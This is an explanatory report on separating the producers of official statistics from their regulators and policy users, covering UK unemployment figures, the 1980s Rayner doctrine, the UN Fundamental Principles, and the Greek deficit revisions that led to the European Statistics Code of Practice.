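# Separating the producers of official statistics from their regulators and policy users

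## Who makes, checks and uses official statistics, and why the roles conflict

Official statistics are figures that public bodies, or organisations acting for them, produce under published rules for use by government and the public. They include the unemployment rate, inflation, gross domestic product and census results. Ministers use them to set policy, and voters and opposition parties use them to judge ministers. A government therefore has a stake in figures that it pays for and that its own employees often calculate. Since the 1980s, statisticians and legislators have tried to manage this conflict by separating the people who produce the figures from those who are judged by them and, in some places, from those who check them.

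The producer of a statistic is the body that designs, collects, calculates and publishes it. A statistics regulator sets standards for producers, judges whether they comply and publishes its judgments. A policy user is a minister, department or other decision-maker who acts on the statistic and may be judged by it. In Britain, the largest producer is the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and the regulator is the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR). Lievesley's (2024) government-commissioned *Independent Review of the UK Statistics Authority* called a standing regulator unique to the United Kingdom's system; elsewhere, peer reviewers do some of the same work.

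A similar conflict can arise outside government. If a company asks members of the public how an AI model should behave and then trains the model on their answers, it both produces the data and uses it.

### One unemployment figure, from questionnaire to speech

In April 2026 the ONS put British unemployment at 4.9% for December 2025 to February 2026, down from 5.2% in the previous month's release, according to FE News' *ONS Labour Market April 2026, Unemployment Rate Drops To 4.9%* (2026). The drop mattered to politicians. In a Commons exchange that March, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the opposition's spokesman had criticised the government over the rise from 4.2% to 5.2%. There are six points between the questionnaire and the minister's reply at which someone with a stake in the figure could change it or how the public understands it.

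The ONS explains that it follows the International Labour Organization's definition of unemployment, which covers people without a job who have looked for work in the past four weeks and could start within two, or who have found a job and are waiting to start it within two weeks. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the number either working or unemployed. News Anyway's *UK unemployment rate falls to 4.6% as vacancies drop 22,000 to 690,000* (2026) gives 1.684 million unemployed and 34.625 million employed for July to September 2026, so the rate is 1.684 / 36.309, or 4.6%. When an unemployed person stops looking for work, they are no longer counted in either number, and the rate falls although nobody has found a job. Something similar happened in April. In *Unemployment rate unexpectedly falls as fewer students look for work*, James Smith, an economist at the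 bank ING, attributed the drop almost entirely to people who were neither working nor looking, a change the ONS had noticed particularly among students. A minister who was free to shorten the four weeks to one could lower the rate in the same way, but following the international definition removes that choice.

The Claimant Count, a separate monthly figure for people on unemployment-related benefits, has no such protection. It includes people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, if the benefit rules place them in a "searching for work" group. A government can therefore change the count by changing who belongs in that group, even if statisticians do nothing improper.

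The unemployment rate is estimated from the Labour Force Survey, a household survey whose dataset held 80,078 people in the first quarter of 2026 (ONS, 2026). Whoever pays for the interviewers influences how many households answer and which ones. From January 2024 the ONS improved the survey and obtained more responses from employed people, so part of the later growth in measured employment came from better collection rather than from the economy. There is no need to suspect a motive for that change, but it suggests that a funder could also move the figure with a targeted cut to spending on interviewers.

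After that, statisticians weight the answers to represent the population, fill in missing cases and adjust for seasonal patterns. Several methods are usually defensible, so someone could choose one for its result and still justify it on technical grounds. In September 2026 the ONS postponed a new seasonal adjustment of its jobs series because a review showed the approach needed deeper work. If an adviser had ordered the same delay to avoid an awkward number, outsiders would have seen much the same announcement, so it matters who decides. Under the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), the producer's statisticians choose methods, content and timing on professional grounds, with the approval of the organisation's chief statistician or head of profession.

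Timing offers a way to manage a bad figure without altering it, by holding it until after a vote or burying it on a busy day. The code requires producers to publish a twelve-month calendar, to give a specific date four weeks ahead where possible, and to release at a standard time, usually 9.30 in the morning. The November 2026 figures, which showed another fall in unemployment, came out on the same day as a report by the former minister Alan Milburn proposing major reforms for young people out of work, as LBC's *Jobless rate eases back unexpectedly as vacancies tumble further* noted. With a calendar fixed in advance, nobody has much reason to ask whether the ONS picked the day to suit the report. (Ministers in some departments still see finished figures before the public does, under policies such as that of DSIT (2026), the science department.)

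The ONS advised caution about the April figures because it had overhauled their collection, LBC reported. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, warned that war in the Middle East was likely to hurt employment, but said the figures showed "an improvement in the labour market at the beginning of the year". His statement appeared in Vibe 107.6's coverage and in GB News' *Unemployment falls to 4.9% but hiring slowdown raises 'stagflation' risk*. He was free to describe the figures this way, but the code forbids ministerial statements inside the statistical release, where readers might take them for the statisticians' own view.

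Finally, someone can stop the series. Under the code, a producer needs its chief statistician's approval to do so, but the chief statistician can't keep a series going without funding. Lievesley gives the example of the Coronavirus Infection Survey, which estimated how many people in the United Kingdom had Covid-19. It ended in March 2023 after the UK Health Security Agency, a government body, withdrew the funding, and a smaller survey later replaced it. The public lost most of the information the original survey had provided, without anyone having to falsify figures.

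### Two separations, and the means of each

Separating the producers of statistics from policy users makes it harder for people whom a figure may embarrass to put pressure on those who calculate it. A regulator that shares a boss, a budget or a reputation with the producer has reasons to overlook problems, so separating those two roles makes lenient checks less likely. A country can have either separation without the other. An independent statistical office may have no outside regulator. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) produces statistics within a ministry, yet many of them are "accredited", which DWP says means that the Office for Statistics Regulation has independently reviewed them and confirmed that they comply with the code.

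The same five instruments serve both purposes, with different content.

| Means | Producer from policy user | Producer from regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute gives the producer duties to the public and makes it answer to parliament, not to a minister | A statute gives the regulator its own duty to assess producers and publish its judgments |
| Appointment and dismissal | Ministers cannot remove the chief statistician over an unwelcome figure | The producer's head neither chooses nor manages the regulator's head |
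| Budget | Ministers cannot cut funds in reply to a result | The producer does not control the regulator's money |
| Control of methods | Statisticians choose definitions, samples and calculations | The regulator sets standards but leaves the choice of method to the producer, so that it never marks its own work |
| Control of release | Statisticians fix the date and write the commentary | The regulator publishes criticism without the producer's consent |

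Real arrangements don't fully separate these roles. The ONS belongs to the UK Statistics Authority, a statutory body that reports to Parliament rather than to a minister. But the Minister for the Cabinet Office appoints the authority's board members, after consulting its chair and the devolved governments. The authority also settles its budget with the Treasury, which the ONS lists among the key users of the Labour Force Survey, along with the Bank of England and the Department for Work and Pensions. Some policy user has to supply the money unless parliament votes it directly, so in practice it matters how visible and how slow a hostile budget cut would be.

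Each separation can be either structural or functional. Structural separation places the two roles in different legal bodies, with separate heads, budgets and lines of accountability. Functional separation keeps them in one legal body but gives them separate staff, budgets and reporting lines. McFadden is structurally separated from the production of the unemployment rate, but only functionally separated from the production of his own department's statistics. Britain's regulator is also functionally separated from the ONS. Both are part of the same authority, but the regulator's head reports to the authority's chair, not to the head of the ONS.

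Functional separation often works through a split reporting line. At Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England, the head of profession for statistics reports to senior colleagues on operational matters and directly to the National Statistician, the head of the profession nationally, on the production of statistics. This arrangement has the advantage of keeping statisticians close to the data and to the people who understand them. The energy department (DESNZ) says its statisticians work closely with policy colleagues while keeping production "entirely independent from political influence", but an outsider cannot easily test that claim. The weakness is that statisticians and policy staff share an employer, which still decides on promotions and next year's posts. Lievesley saw a threat to integrity when statisticians gather the performance figures used to hold their own departments' ministers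 to account, and she wanted those statisticians to have support if anyone pressed them to manipulate data.

When the producer of statistics is legally separate from the departments that use them, any pressure on it has to come from another organisation and is more likely to leave a letter or a witness. But separation can also make it harder to get data, because tax and benefit departments hold much of the best data and a separate producer has to ask for it. Lievesley found that departments often saw the risks of sharing data but little benefit to themselves, and that this slowed the production of statistics. So it is not obvious that more separation always improves the quality of the figures.

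### A small model of bias

The model below illustrates the effect of the two separations. It is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

A producer can shift a published figure by *b* points in the direction that the policy user prefers. Each point brings the producer a gain *g*, which might be an easier budget round or a reappointment. With probability *p* someone detects the shift, and the producer then pays a penalty of *c* × *b*² / 2. The square means that a small shift, which can pass for a judgment call, costs little, while a large one costs a great deal. The producer's expected net gain is

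*g* × *b* − *p* × *c* × *b*² / 2.

This is greatest where a little more bias would add as much expected penalty as gain, that is, where *g* = *p* × *c* × *b*. The chosen bias is therefore

*b* = *g* / (*p* × *c*).

Separating the producer from the policy user should lower *g*, because a minister who cannot hire, fire or fund has less to offer. Separating the producer from the regulator should raise *p*, because the checker has less reason to look away. With *c* fixed at 10:

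| Case | *g* | *p* | Chosen bias *b* | Net gain from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither separation | 6 | 0.2 | 3 | 9 |
| Gain halved | 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Detection doubled | 6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Both | 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.125 |

Halving the gain and doubling detection reduce the bias equally, and together they cut it to a quarter. But they differ in how much cheating is worth to the producer, shown in the last column. Suppose a producer loses 3 in conscience or professional standing for any falsification, however small. A producer with the halved gain then stays honest, because cheating is worth only 2.25, while one who faces doubled detection still cheats, because 4.5 exceeds 3. If statisticians have such scruples, as most probably do, reducing the gain does more to keep them honest than improving detection. This result depends on the model's functional form, though, and the model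 doesn't show that a real reform would halve the gain or double detection. Separation might even lower the probability of detection, *p*, if an outside regulator sees less of the working papers than a colleague in the same office would.

Suspicion does harm whether or not anyone cheats. Suppose readers think it equally likely that the producer is honest and that it shades the unemployment rate down by 0.3 percentage points. On average, they will take a published 4.9% to mean 5.05%. If the producer was honest, that estimate is wrong, and publishing more honest figures of the same kind will not correct it. The OSR says in the code that audiences weigh the conduct and track record of everyone who provides a number, from the author of the bulletin to the minister quoting it. A producer can therefore lose credibility through a speech that it did not write. Visible separation gives readers a reason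 to adjust the published figures less, which is a benefit even where nobody was tampering.

### Why separation does not cure error

In the model, *bias* means a shift that serves somebody's interest. Statisticians also use the word for any systematic lean in the data, such as the one that appears when some kinds of household answer a survey less often than others. Here that lean counts as *error*, along with chance variation in the sample and mistakes in coding answers. A published figure is the truth plus bias plus error, and the two separations directly affect only the bias.

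The Labour Force Survey had two ordinary problems in 2026, and nobody gained from either. In May an operational mistake left its telephone interviewing short of staff. The ONS judged that this had a minimal effect on the headline rates and a small but noticeable one on hours worked. When the unemployment rate for July to September fell to 4.6%, the ONS explained that part of the fall came from the rotation of the sample, because the households leaving the survey had higher unemployment than those joining it, as News Anyway reported. More distance from ministers would not have prevented the staff shortage in May, and a stricter regulator could at most have found the fault sooner and pressed the ONS to fix it.

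Error does make bias harder to detect. McFadden welcomed a rate of 4.9%, and CBI (2026) recorded it at 5.0% a month later. Movements of that size are routine in a sample survey, so it would be very hard to detect someone who took a tenth of a point off the series. In the model, noisy data lower *p*, so outsiders will find it harder to verify the honesty of a producer that cannot afford a good survey.

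## The UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, 1980 to 2014

The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, ten short rules that the United Nations adopted in 1994, rest on the view that citizens are entitled to the figures. In the 1980s the British government took roughly the opposite view, that it should collect statistics only for its own use. That view gives a government little reason to keep ministers away from the people who produce the statistics.

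### The Rayner review

In January 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government asked Sir Derek Rayner, of the retailer Marks and Spencer, to oversee a review of its statistical services. Departments examined their own statistics, and Rayner sent the prime minister some 30 recommendations that December. The government published its decisions in a White Paper in April 1981. HM Treasury's *Statistics* (1998), a consultation paper from a later government, quotes the central rule that government should collect information "primarily because the Government needs it for its own business", not primarily for publication. This rule became known as the Rayner doctrine.

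According to Hansard (1981), the record of Parliament, the government aimed to save £25 million a year by 1984, a quarter of the service's cost, and to remove about 2,500 posts, slightly more than a quarter of the total. This would leave 6,500 staff and a cost of £75 million a year.

Most surveys continued in a reduced form. Sir George Young, a junior health minister, told the Commons in July 1981 that the government would reduce the sample of the General Household Survey and seek to save at least a quarter of the cost of the International Passenger Survey. The government also hoped to merge the Family Expenditure Survey with the National Food Survey, but this did not happen until 2001. Rayner wanted departments to pay for one-off surveys from their existing research budgets, without receiving the money the central survey office had been spending on such surveys.

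Alfred Morris, the opposition MP who opened the debate, pointed out that smaller samples do the most harm to figures for small groups. Cutting interviews by a quarter widens the margin of error by about 15%, which hardly matters for a national average but can make a figure for one region or minority useless. Morris also quoted Sir Claus Moser, a former head of the statistical service, who said the review treated the need for statistics like the need for paper clips and ignored the government's duty to inform the public. According to Hansard, Young replied that costs can be measured, while the value of a statistic is more often a matter of judgment. He denied any intention to do without the information needed to plan services or monitor policy.

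The cuts were less destructive than critics had feared. Ministers rejected some recommendations, including one to move maternity statistics outside central government, and Thomas (1996) notes in *Statistics as Organizational Products* that government survey work expanded again later in the decade. The doctrine did more lasting damage because it let the government decide what to measure. If government need is the test, ministers can decline to collect information they would rather not have.

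Trust in the figures was poor by the end of the 1980s. HM Treasury's paper cites a finding by the Royal Statistical Society, the statisticians' professional body, of "a serious erosion of public confidence". It also cites a 1991 *Economist* panel of statisticians that ranked Britain ninth of ten countries for trustworthy statistics, though the Treasury had doubts about the method. Peter Moore, who had led the society's inquiry, argued in his 1994 lecture *Official Statistics* that Rayner's principle did particular harm because ministers already had complete choice over which statistics to collect.

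It is hard to say how much of this distrust Rayner caused, and much of it concerned unemployment. According to Malcolm (1989), Labour complained that the method of compiling the employment figures had changed 11 times in nine years, and the government answered that its own statisticians had recommended the changes. The ONS began researching public perceptions only in 1996, too late to provide a baseline from before the cuts. In its March 1997 survey, only one in four of those who had heard of the Retail Prices Index thought it generally correct.

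Producers of statistics, as well as ministers, had interests to protect. The Independent reported a complaint by the statistician Muriel Nissel that Bill McLennan, then head of the statistical service, had kept her article out of the official yearbook *Social Trends*. The article was about the effect of the 1980s cuts on social statistics. If her account is right, a producer suppressed criticism of official statistics, and more distance from ministers would not necessarily have prevented it.

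In 1990 Moore's working party proposed a centralised statistical service, a statistics act, more research on methods and an advisory commission reporting to Parliament. The government rejected the report at once. In 1992 Fred Smith, a statistician at Southampton University, suggested a narrower separation, in which Parliament would fund and control the few figures voters use to judge a government, such as prices and unemployment, and ministers would keep the rest. Moore objected that definitions need constant revision, that a government unhappy with Parliament's figures might produce rival ones, and that ministers would be tempted to steer policy towards the figures Parliament controlled.

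The doctrine ended quietly. A 1993 White Paper described official statistics as offering the citizen "a window on the work and performance of government itself". But the underlying question has persisted. Writing for the Royal Statistical Society, Garrett and Cumbers (2024) described as "potentially troubling" a new government statement that its own needs for statistics take precedence.

### How the Principles came about

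The push for an international text came from Central Europe and the former Soviet Union, where the problem was more basic than Britain's. Throughout the Cold War, the Conference of European Statisticians had brought together statisticians from market and planned economies at regular meetings in Geneva. When the communist states collapsed, their official statistics entered what the United Nations' *Implementation of the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2003) called an "existential crisis". Statistical offices had to win public trust, and new governments had to learn what such an office was for. An agreed text presumably also gave chief statisticians a document to cite when ministers asked for more favourable figures.

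Poland led the drafting group, which also included Bulgaria, France, Romania, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey, the European Union's statistical office and the International Statistical Institute. According to the International Association for Official Statistics, the group met three times in 1990 and 1991 and drew on American, French and international codes of professional ethics. Those codes dealt with the conduct of statisticians, whereas most of the Principles are addressed to statistical agencies.

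The UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the Principles on 15 April 1992. UN staff sent them to other regions that August, according to the United Nations' *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (1994). A working group that met in Bangkok in 1993 judged the Principles applicable to all nations, and an African conference in Addis Ababa in March 1994 considered them universally significant, according to the preamble that the American National Academies reprint. The UN Statistical Commission, where national statisticians set international standards, adopted the Principles in 1994 with small changes to the preamble. It reaffirmed them in 2013, and the General Assembly endorsed them on 29 January 2014.

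### What the ten principles require

The table paraphrases the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014). The last column shows how many national offices told the UN in 2003 that they had fully implemented each principle.

| No. | Content | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agencies compile useful statistics and make them available impartially to government, the economy and the public | 51 of 112 |
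| 2 | Agencies choose methods on strictly professional grounds | 66 of 112 |
| 3 | Agencies explain their sources, methods and procedures | 48 of 112 |
| 4 | Agencies may comment on misinterpretation and misuse | 41 of 111 |
| 5 | Agencies choose data sources by quality, timeliness, cost and burden on respondents | 54 of 111 |
| 6 | Data on individuals and firms stay confidential and serve only statistical purposes | 90 of 112 |
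| 7 | The laws and rules of the statistical system are public | 86 of 112 |
| 8 | Agencies within a country coordinate their work | 34 of 110 |
| 9 | Agencies use international concepts, classifications and methods | 50 of 111 |
| 10 | Countries cooperate to improve their statistics | Not asked |

Principle 1 contradicts the Rayner doctrine most directly, because it bases impartial release on "citizens' entitlement to public information". It applies only to statistics that pass a "test of practical utility". That test can't be usefulness to government alone, because the principle names the public among those whom statistics serve, though a minister looking for savings could try to exploit the phrase. The principle does not expressly forbid giving ministers figures early.

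Under principle 2, statisticians choose the methods for collecting, processing, storing and presenting data on professional grounds. The principle does not cover which subjects they study or when they release results. A government that stopped a survey would not clearly breach principle 2, and one that held back bad unemployment figures until after an election would more plausibly breach principle 1. Britain's current code is broader because it also lets statisticians decide content and timing.

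Principle 3 requires agencies to describe their sources and procedures, but not to release the data needed to repeat their calculations. Its stated purpose is to help readers interpret the data correctly. It also makes manipulation riskier, because an outsider who knows the method can ask why it changed.

Principle 4 entitles a statistical agency to comment when someone misuses its figures but does not require it to. A chief statistician who is worried about next year's budget can therefore stay silent without breaking the principle. The UN Statistics Division's heading for the principle, "Prevention of Misuse", is not in the General Assembly's resolution and overstates what the principle does.

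Principle 6 separates producers from other parts of government in a different way, by keeping individual answers confidential. A ministry may use the published unemployment rate, but it may not use one household's survey answers to check a benefit claim. The rule also protects accuracy, since people who expect their answers to reach a tax inspector have a reason to lie.

Under principle 7, governments must publish the laws and rules that govern their statistics, so outsiders can see who holds which powers. The principle sets no standard for what those laws contain. A law requiring a minister's approval before every release of economic growth figures would satisfy principle 7 if the government published it.

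### What the text leaves out

The resolution's preamble calls professional independence and accountability "crucial" and adds that legal and institutional frameworks must guarantee the values behind statistical work. But none of the ten principles mentions independence. They secure two of the means of separation set out in the previous section, control of methods and, less firmly, control of release. They do not cover who appoints or dismisses the chief statistician or who sets the budget.

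The principles don't require a separate regulator either. Producers are to behave professionally and policy users are not to interfere, but nobody has the task of checking either group. There is no complaints procedure or penalty, and an Assembly endorsement does not legally bind governments. The European decision (UNECE, 1992) provides for the Conference of European Statisticians to discuss the principles at least every three years and report back, but the Assembly's resolution has no equivalent clause.

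Fewer governments might well have adopted a stricter text, and a shared standard had some value for statistical offices that were starting again. Stronger arrangements came later from outside the UN, including a more detailed European code after the Greek deficit scandal and a British Act of 2007 that put a regulator in the same authority as the main producer.

### How offices rated themselves

In 2003 the UN's statistical staff sent a questionnaire of 54 questions to 194 national offices, and 112 replied. Ninety-eight per cent said they chose their methods without political interference, and 95% reported no interference in their work plans. Some offices said interference had not yet been a problem because the work was so technical and politicians understood so little of it.

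The answers about publication were less reassuring. One office in five needed political approval to publish in specific cases, including census results, consumer prices, poverty and gross domestic product. About a third had no advance release calendar. About three quarters said that, in principle, all users received statistics at the same time, but some of these countries made exceptions for ministers. An office can therefore choose its methods freely, as principle 2 requires, and still need permission to publish the results.

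All of this evidence comes from statistical offices reporting on themselves. An office that needs a minister's permission to release growth figures may also be careful about what it tells the UN. Offices also understood the questions differently. The United Nations noted that some offices that reported no political interference in their plans also mentioned the influence of "political" users or budget limits.

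The survey also received no reply from 82 of the 194 offices. The response rate was 83% among developed countries but only 31% among the least developed. About 22 offices reported needing approval, so even if every answer was honest, the share among all 194 could be anywhere between 11% and 54%, depending on the offices that did not reply. The survey is therefore better evidence that political approval existed than of how common it was.

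More recent UN work has concentrated on advice. The UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* describes a Consultative Advisory Board, which the Statistical Commission endorsed at its 56th session, in 2025, to help national offices apply the Principles as data sources and technology change. The division also offers separate guidelines for producers and for policymakers. Those for policymakers cover safeguards for professional independence and sufficient, stable resources, so they address budgets, which the ten principles omit. However, these guidelines are recommendations that a government can disregard.

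## Greek deficit figures and the European Statistics Code of Practice, from 2004

The UN Principles provide for no inspector, and countries have little reason to want one for most of each other's statistics, but they do for government deficits in the European Union. EU rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP), and a state that exceeds the limit can face orders to correct it and, if it uses the euro, fines. Each government reports its own deficit twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office and a department of the European Commission. A finance minister would like to report a deficit below 3%, but the other governments that share the currency need an accurate figure. In 2004 and again in 2009, they learned that Greece's figures had been far too low.

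### The 2004 revisions

In March 2004 the Greek authorities reported a deficit of 1.7% of GDP for 2003. Voters elected a new government that month, and it immediately began what the Greek Ministry of Economy and Finance (2005) called a "far reaching fiscal audit". The figure rose to 3.2% in May and 4.6% in September. According to BBC News' *Greece warned on false euro data*, Eurostat then raised the deficits for 1997 to 2003 by an average of 2.1% of GDP, which put all of them above 3%. EU governments had admitted Greece to the euro from 2001 based on its 1999 figures.

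According to a Commission communication reproduced by EU Monitor, the figures changed between May and September mainly because the Greek authorities had recorded too little spending on military equipment, too little interest, and too large a surplus in the social security funds. The funds' surplus is offset against the state's deficit in a single total, so overstating the surplus hides part of the deficit. A government may pay for military equipment such as an aircraft over several years and receive it in another, so people can disagree about which year's accounts should include the cost. A careless or pressured office may leave it out of every year.

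The new government had its own interest in the result, because spending that it assigned to earlier years counted against its predecessor and would not count again later. That interest doesn't make the revisions wrong, and by the ministry's account Eurostat's report of November 2004 settled the open questions. But it shows that a policy user can gain from an overstated deficit as well as an understated one, which became important in the later case against Greece's chief statistician.

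Eurostat had published Greece's low deficit figures for years. In December 2004 the European Commission (2004) blamed the Greek authorities, but also Eurostat's handling of budget data and the reporting system as a whole.

### What the Code requires

The European Statistics Code of Practice was part of the response. A committee of national statistical offices and Eurostat adopted it in 2005, and that committee's successor revised it in 2011 and 2017, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Code of practice of European Statistics*. The current version has 16 principles and 84 more specific indicators that a reviewer can check, as Estatísticas da Justiça's *European Statistics Code of Practice* explains. The first of three groups of principles covers the institutional environment, including independence, a mandate to collect data, adequate resources, confidentiality and impartiality.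 The second covers statistical processes, such as sound methods and a tolerable burden on respondents, and the third covers outputs, such as accuracy, punctuality and comparability.

Professional independence comes first. The table paraphrases its indicators in the European Statistical System's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2017).

| Indicator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | The law protects the statistical office from political and other outside interference |
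| 1.2 | The head ranks high enough to deal directly with senior policymakers and is of the highest professional calibre |
| 1.3 | The head is responsible for keeping the office's work independent |
| 1.4 | The head alone decides on methods, standards and procedures, and on the content and timing of releases |
| 1.5 | The office publishes its work programme and reports on progress |
| 1.6 | The office keeps its releases separate from political statements |
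| 1.7 | The office comments in public on statistical issues, including misuse, where it thinks this suitable |
| 1.8 | Only professional competence counts in choosing the head, and the law lists the grounds for dismissal, which may not compromise independence |

Most of this goes further than the UN text. Indicator 1.8, which fills the UN text's gap on dismissal, dates from the 2011 revision, after the second Greek crisis. Insee's *The European Statistics Code of Practice* describes how the 2017 revision took account of new data sources and technology and added a principle on coordination, numbered 1bis to keep the other numbers unchanged. Funding remains the weak point, because the Code can only call for adequate resources.

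The Code is, in its own words, "a self-regulatory instrument". Statisticians adopted it for themselves, although only governments and parliaments can meet several of its indicators. The Commission recommended it to member states in May 2005, but the recommendation was not binding. The Greek statistical office accepted the Code but remained part of the economy ministry, whose budget results it helped to report.

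### Five figures for the 2009 deficit

The second crisis began with another change of government, in October 2009. Over the next thirteen months, the reported deficit for 2009 rose to four times the original forecast.

| Date | Status of the figure | Deficit for 2009, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Forecast by the outgoing government | 3.7 |
| October 2009 | Forecast by the new government | 12.5 |
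| January 2010 | Updated estimate | about 12¾ |
| April 2010 | First reported result | 13.6 |
| November 2010 | Corrected result from the new statistical authority | 15.4 |

The largest revision was therefore from one forecast to another. EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* (2010) describes the downgrades and the anger in other capitals that followed it. On 21 October 2009 Eurostat placed a reservation on the Greek data, a public warning that it did not vouch for them, which was still in force in early 2010 according to the Council's decision on EUR-Lex. When the figure rose from about 12¾% to 13.6% in April, an EU official told MNI (2010) that this was no surprise, since both sides had understood the earlier number to be a forecast.

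The European Commission found "deliberate misreporting of figures by the Greek authorities in 2009", which differs from the large forecasting errors that a recession can cause without dishonesty. Its *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributed some of the trouble to poor methods and sloppy procedures, which fall under error in the terms used earlier. It attributed the rest to weak governance, which allows bias, because responsibilities were unclear and nothing secured the statistical office's independence from the finance ministry.

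The European Commission's *Methodological issues* (2010), an annex to that report, gives an example. Accountants start calculating the deficit from the "working balance", roughly the state budget's revenue less its spending. In most member states this balance is quite stable once the year is over. In Greece it changed from one report to the next, as did the content of the individual items. Unpaid hospital bills were another problem, because EU rules require the deficit to include costs when the state incurs them, even if the hospital has not yet paid its suppliers.

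The last revision, from 13.6% to 15.4% in November 2010, owed much to the reclassification of a group of loss-making state-owned companies as part of government. At the time, EU accounting rules generally counted a state-owned company as part of government if its sales covered less than half its production costs. A state-owned railway that cost 100 million euros a year to run and sold 40 million euros' worth of tickets would generally meet that test, so its losses would be added to the deficit and its debts to the national debt. If it were wrongly classified outside government, only the subsidy it received from the state, if any, would appear in the public accounts.

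The November correction also included currency swaps that Greece had arranged with Goldman Sachs in 2001. The swaps used an artificial exchange rate that gave the state money at the start, to be repaid later, so they amounted to a loan. In April 2010 the official quoted by MNI had said that the swaps were "not in the numbers yet". They mainly affected the debt. The correction raised the debt from about 115% to about 127% of GDP, mostly because of the reclassified companies.

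### A new Greek authority and stronger inspections

In March 2010 the Greek parliament replaced the ministry's statistical office with the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT), which answers to parliament and was therefore structurally separate from policy users. Its new head, Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had made his career at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), took office that August.

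Eurostat gained new powers at about the same time. It had been able to make methodological visits since 2005, but member states had refused to give it the kind of access to their accounts that an auditor has. They agreed in July 2010, and the amended regulation let Eurostat examine the underlying government records. Eurostat makes regular "dialogue visits" to every member state, but makes methodological visits only when it seriously doubts a country's figures. It made one to Athens in autumn 2010. All member states had reported by the deadline of 1 October, and according to the European Parliament's summary, the Greek authorities sent a further notification on 10 November, after the visit. Eurostat published the 15.4% figure and lifted its reservation.

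Later revisions have changed the 2009 deficit figure by only a few tenths of a percentage point. This is some evidence that the combination of ELSTAT's independence and on-site inspectors worked, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How parts of the Code became law

The Council and Parliament passed Regulation 223/2009, the EU's main statistical law, in March 2009, before the second crisis broke. It made professional independence a legal principle for European statistics, the figures that EU programmes require, and referred to the Code for the detail. A Greek official who distorted the deficit figures that summer was therefore breaking EU law as well as a professional code, which is a reason not to expect too much from legal force alone.

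In 2010 the rule that the head of a national statistical office alone decides on methods and releases was in the Code, but not in the articles of the regulation. A 2015 amendment put it in the articles. National heads are now solely responsible in law for the methods, content and timing of European statistics, and they may neither seek nor take instructions from a government. The amendment also requires transparent appointments, forbids dismissal on grounds that compromise independence, and gives the head of Eurostat similar protection. A further amendment in 2024 dealt mainly with data, including access to records that private companies hold.

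### Who checks compliance

Peer reviews cover the Code as a whole. Each statistical office assesses itself, visiting experts question its staff and users, and the office then agrees a list of improvements that Eurostat follows up. There have been three rounds so far, in 2006–2008, 2013–2015 and 2021–2023. The first ended before the 2009 crisis and did not prevent it. Reviewers examine laws, procedures and organisation but don't recalculate the deficit. A statistician who reviews a colleague's office one year may also have their own office reviewed by that colleague the next.

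Eurostat's visits examine the figures themselves, but only for deficits and debt. Since 2011, the Council has also been able to fine a euro-area state up to 0.2% of GDP, after a Commission investigation, for misreporting these figures intentionally or through serious negligence. It fined Spain €18.93 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had failed to report health spending properly.

The European Statistical Governance Advisory Board monitors both Eurostat and the wider system. It has seven outside members, whom the Council and Parliament appoint, and it has reported on compliance with the Code every year since 2009. It can make recommendations but cannot enforce them.

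None of these bodies is a standing regulator like Britain's. Eurostat comes closest, but it is part of the European Commission, which uses the figures. On 3 February 2010, according to European Sources Online, the Commission adopted recommendations on Greece's deficit and structural reforms and opened legal proceedings against Greece over its duty to report reliable budget statistics. The Commission was soon negotiating the terms of Greece's rescue loans alongside the IMF and the European Central Bank.

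This could bias Eurostat in either direction. The Commission might welcome a high deficit figure if it wants to discipline a government, or prefer a low one if it wants to avoid a fight with a member state or avoid admitting that it missed something. In both Greek episodes, the figures that passed Eurostat's checks were too low, which fits the second motive better than the first. A simpler explanation is that Eurostat lacked the power to look inside the accounts until 2010, and the two cases don't show which explanation is right.

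The argument for keeping Eurostat inside the Commission is that the Commission can take a government to court over bad data, while a freestanding statistical office would have to ask another body to do so. But the arrangement makes Eurostat less credible. Its head now has legal protection from instructions but is still a Commission official whom the Commission appoints, so the separation is only functional. Greek voters who regarded the Commission as a creditor had some reason to discount Eurostat's approval of Greek figures, and many did.

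### The prosecutions of Andreas Georgiou

Georgiou has faced criminal charges since 2011. According to The Economist's *Significant figure*, the gravest was that he had inflated the 2009 deficit and so forced Greece into its bail-out, allegedly causing €171 billion in damages. The case drew on claims by former members of ELSTAT's board, including Zoi Georganta, according to Greek Reporter. His critics objected in particular that ELSTAT had reclassified companies as part of government without proper study. People on both the left and the right suspected ELSTAT of inflating the deficit. Xafa, in *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT’s Andreas Georgiou continues*, quotes Alexis Tsipras, soon to be prime minister, asking in December 2014 why it had done so, "pushing the country into the eye of the storm".

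The dates contradict the strong version of this charge. Greece agreed its first rescue loans in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office, when the published deficit was already 13.6%. His correction accounts for 1.8 of the 11.7 points between the first forecast and the final figure. The dates do allow a weaker version, that the extra points justified harsher austerity afterwards. But ELSTAT corrected the figures for 2006 to 2009 together, which makes it less likely that the aim was to exaggerate a single year, and Eurostat accepted the result after inspecting the accounts. Courthouse News reported that in 2017 a Commission spokeswoman expressed "full confidence" in ELSTAT's data for 2010 to 2015 and beyond. Anyone who thinks the Commission was a party to the dispute will give that less weight. ISI (2023), a statement by the International Statistical Institute, points out that Greek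 governments have kept using the revised figures throughout the prosecutions, which is harder to explain away.

Judges dismissed the charge three times. The Supreme Court reversed the first two dismissals. The third, in 2019, went against the recommendation of the prosecutor handling the case.

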